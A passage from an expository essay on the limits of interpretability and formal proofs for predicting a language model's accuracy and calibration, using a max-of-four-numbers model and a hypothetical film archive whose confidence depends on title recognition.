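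The proof treats features as acting separately and counts their interactions as possible error. In a standard crosscoder, the largest feature accounted for only 30 per cent of the total feature input to a typical neuron. Training the crosscoder to concentrate this input raised the share to 60 per cent with almost no loss of reconstruction accuracy, but the errors across the whole model were still too large.

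Full understanding has proved difficult even in much smaller networks. In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center released *AlgZoo*, a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters. The largest network that its researchers thought they more or less fully understood had 32 parameters, and they had failed to fully understand one with 432.

One response is to aim for a good estimate instead of certainty. In *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, Hilton (2026) proposes estimating a model's average error from its weights, without running it on examples, at least as accurately as sampling would with the same amount of computation. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) reports a method that does better than sampling, but only for untrained networks of one simple type. The archive's model is much larger and has been trained, so neither proofs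 nor estimates of this kind are currently possible for it.

### What has to come from outside the model

Even a perfect proof technique requires someone to specify what counts as a right answer. This is easy when the task is to find the largest of four numbers. When the task is to name a film's director, the specification would be a list of who directed what, and an archive with a complete list could look up the answer without the model. The method of Gross and colleagues works for any precisely defined score, so in principle a proof could bound the Brier score of a model's stated confidence, but only with an answer key.

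One also has to describe the inputs the model will receive. The guarantees above assume that every sequence of four numbers is equally likely. A guarantee of 95.3 per cent allows errors on almost 790,000 sequences, and most of a user's inputs might be among them.

Finally, a prediction about a new question needs evidence that the same mechanism operates there. A valid proof provides that evidence for the inputs it covers, and Huang and colleagues check for it one question at a time. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) instead certify that features of a model's attention found on one input persist when that input is changed slightly, within a bounded range. A question about a different film would presumably fall outside that range.

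### When a shortcut produces a good record

The mechanism that explains a model's good record can give reason to expect that record to continue, but it can also give reason to expect failure in untested cases.

The models that pick the largest number have a weak spot of this kind. They are right 99.92 per cent of the time on average, but Gross and colleagues found that the copying step is reliable only for numbers above about 6. Only 2,401 of the 16.8 million sequences contain nothing larger than 6. If a model got all of them wrong, its overall accuracy would fall by only 0.014 percentage points, and a random test of 1,000 sequences would have an 87 per cent chance of including none of them. But someone who used the model to find the highest of four football scores would enter mostly sequences like these.

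The familiar-name circuit suggests a similar problem for the archive. Suppose the archive asks its model who directed 500 well-known films, and the model states 90 per cent confidence in each answer and gets 450 right. Researchers then discover that the stated confidence depends only on whether the model recognises the title. It matches the model's accuracy on these questions because a model that recognises a well-known film can usually name the director.

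The archive then opens an exhibition about film crews, and visitors ask who edited the same 500 films. The titles are still familiar, so the model still states 90 per cent confidence, although it probably knows far fewer editors than directors. Someone with only the record might infer that these answers are right nine times in ten. Someone who also knows about the shortcut has reason to doubt that inference, even before anyone marks an answer about an editor.

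Answers about directors given with 90% confidence are still right nine times in ten, but the discovery gives a reason to choose one reference class over another. "Questions about famous films" is too broad, because it combines questions the model usually answers correctly with questions it may get wrong, and the model's confidence is the same for both. A developer using multicalibration would now know to make questions about editors a separate group.

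But we can't tell from the mechanism how often the answers about editors are right. The share could be 20 per cent or 60 per cent, depending on what the model learned in training, so someone would still have to mark a sample of the answers.

If the researchers had instead found that the 90 depended on how clearly the model recalled the particular fact, the archive would have some reason to expect similar calibration for editors. Predicting success is harder to justify than predicting failure, though. One overflow was enough to bring down Ariane 5, but predicting a successful flight would have required knowing that nothing else would go wrong either. Similarly, Lindsey and colleagues say that if their methods found no problem in a model, this would be only very modest evidence against its being dangerous, because they could easily have missed something.
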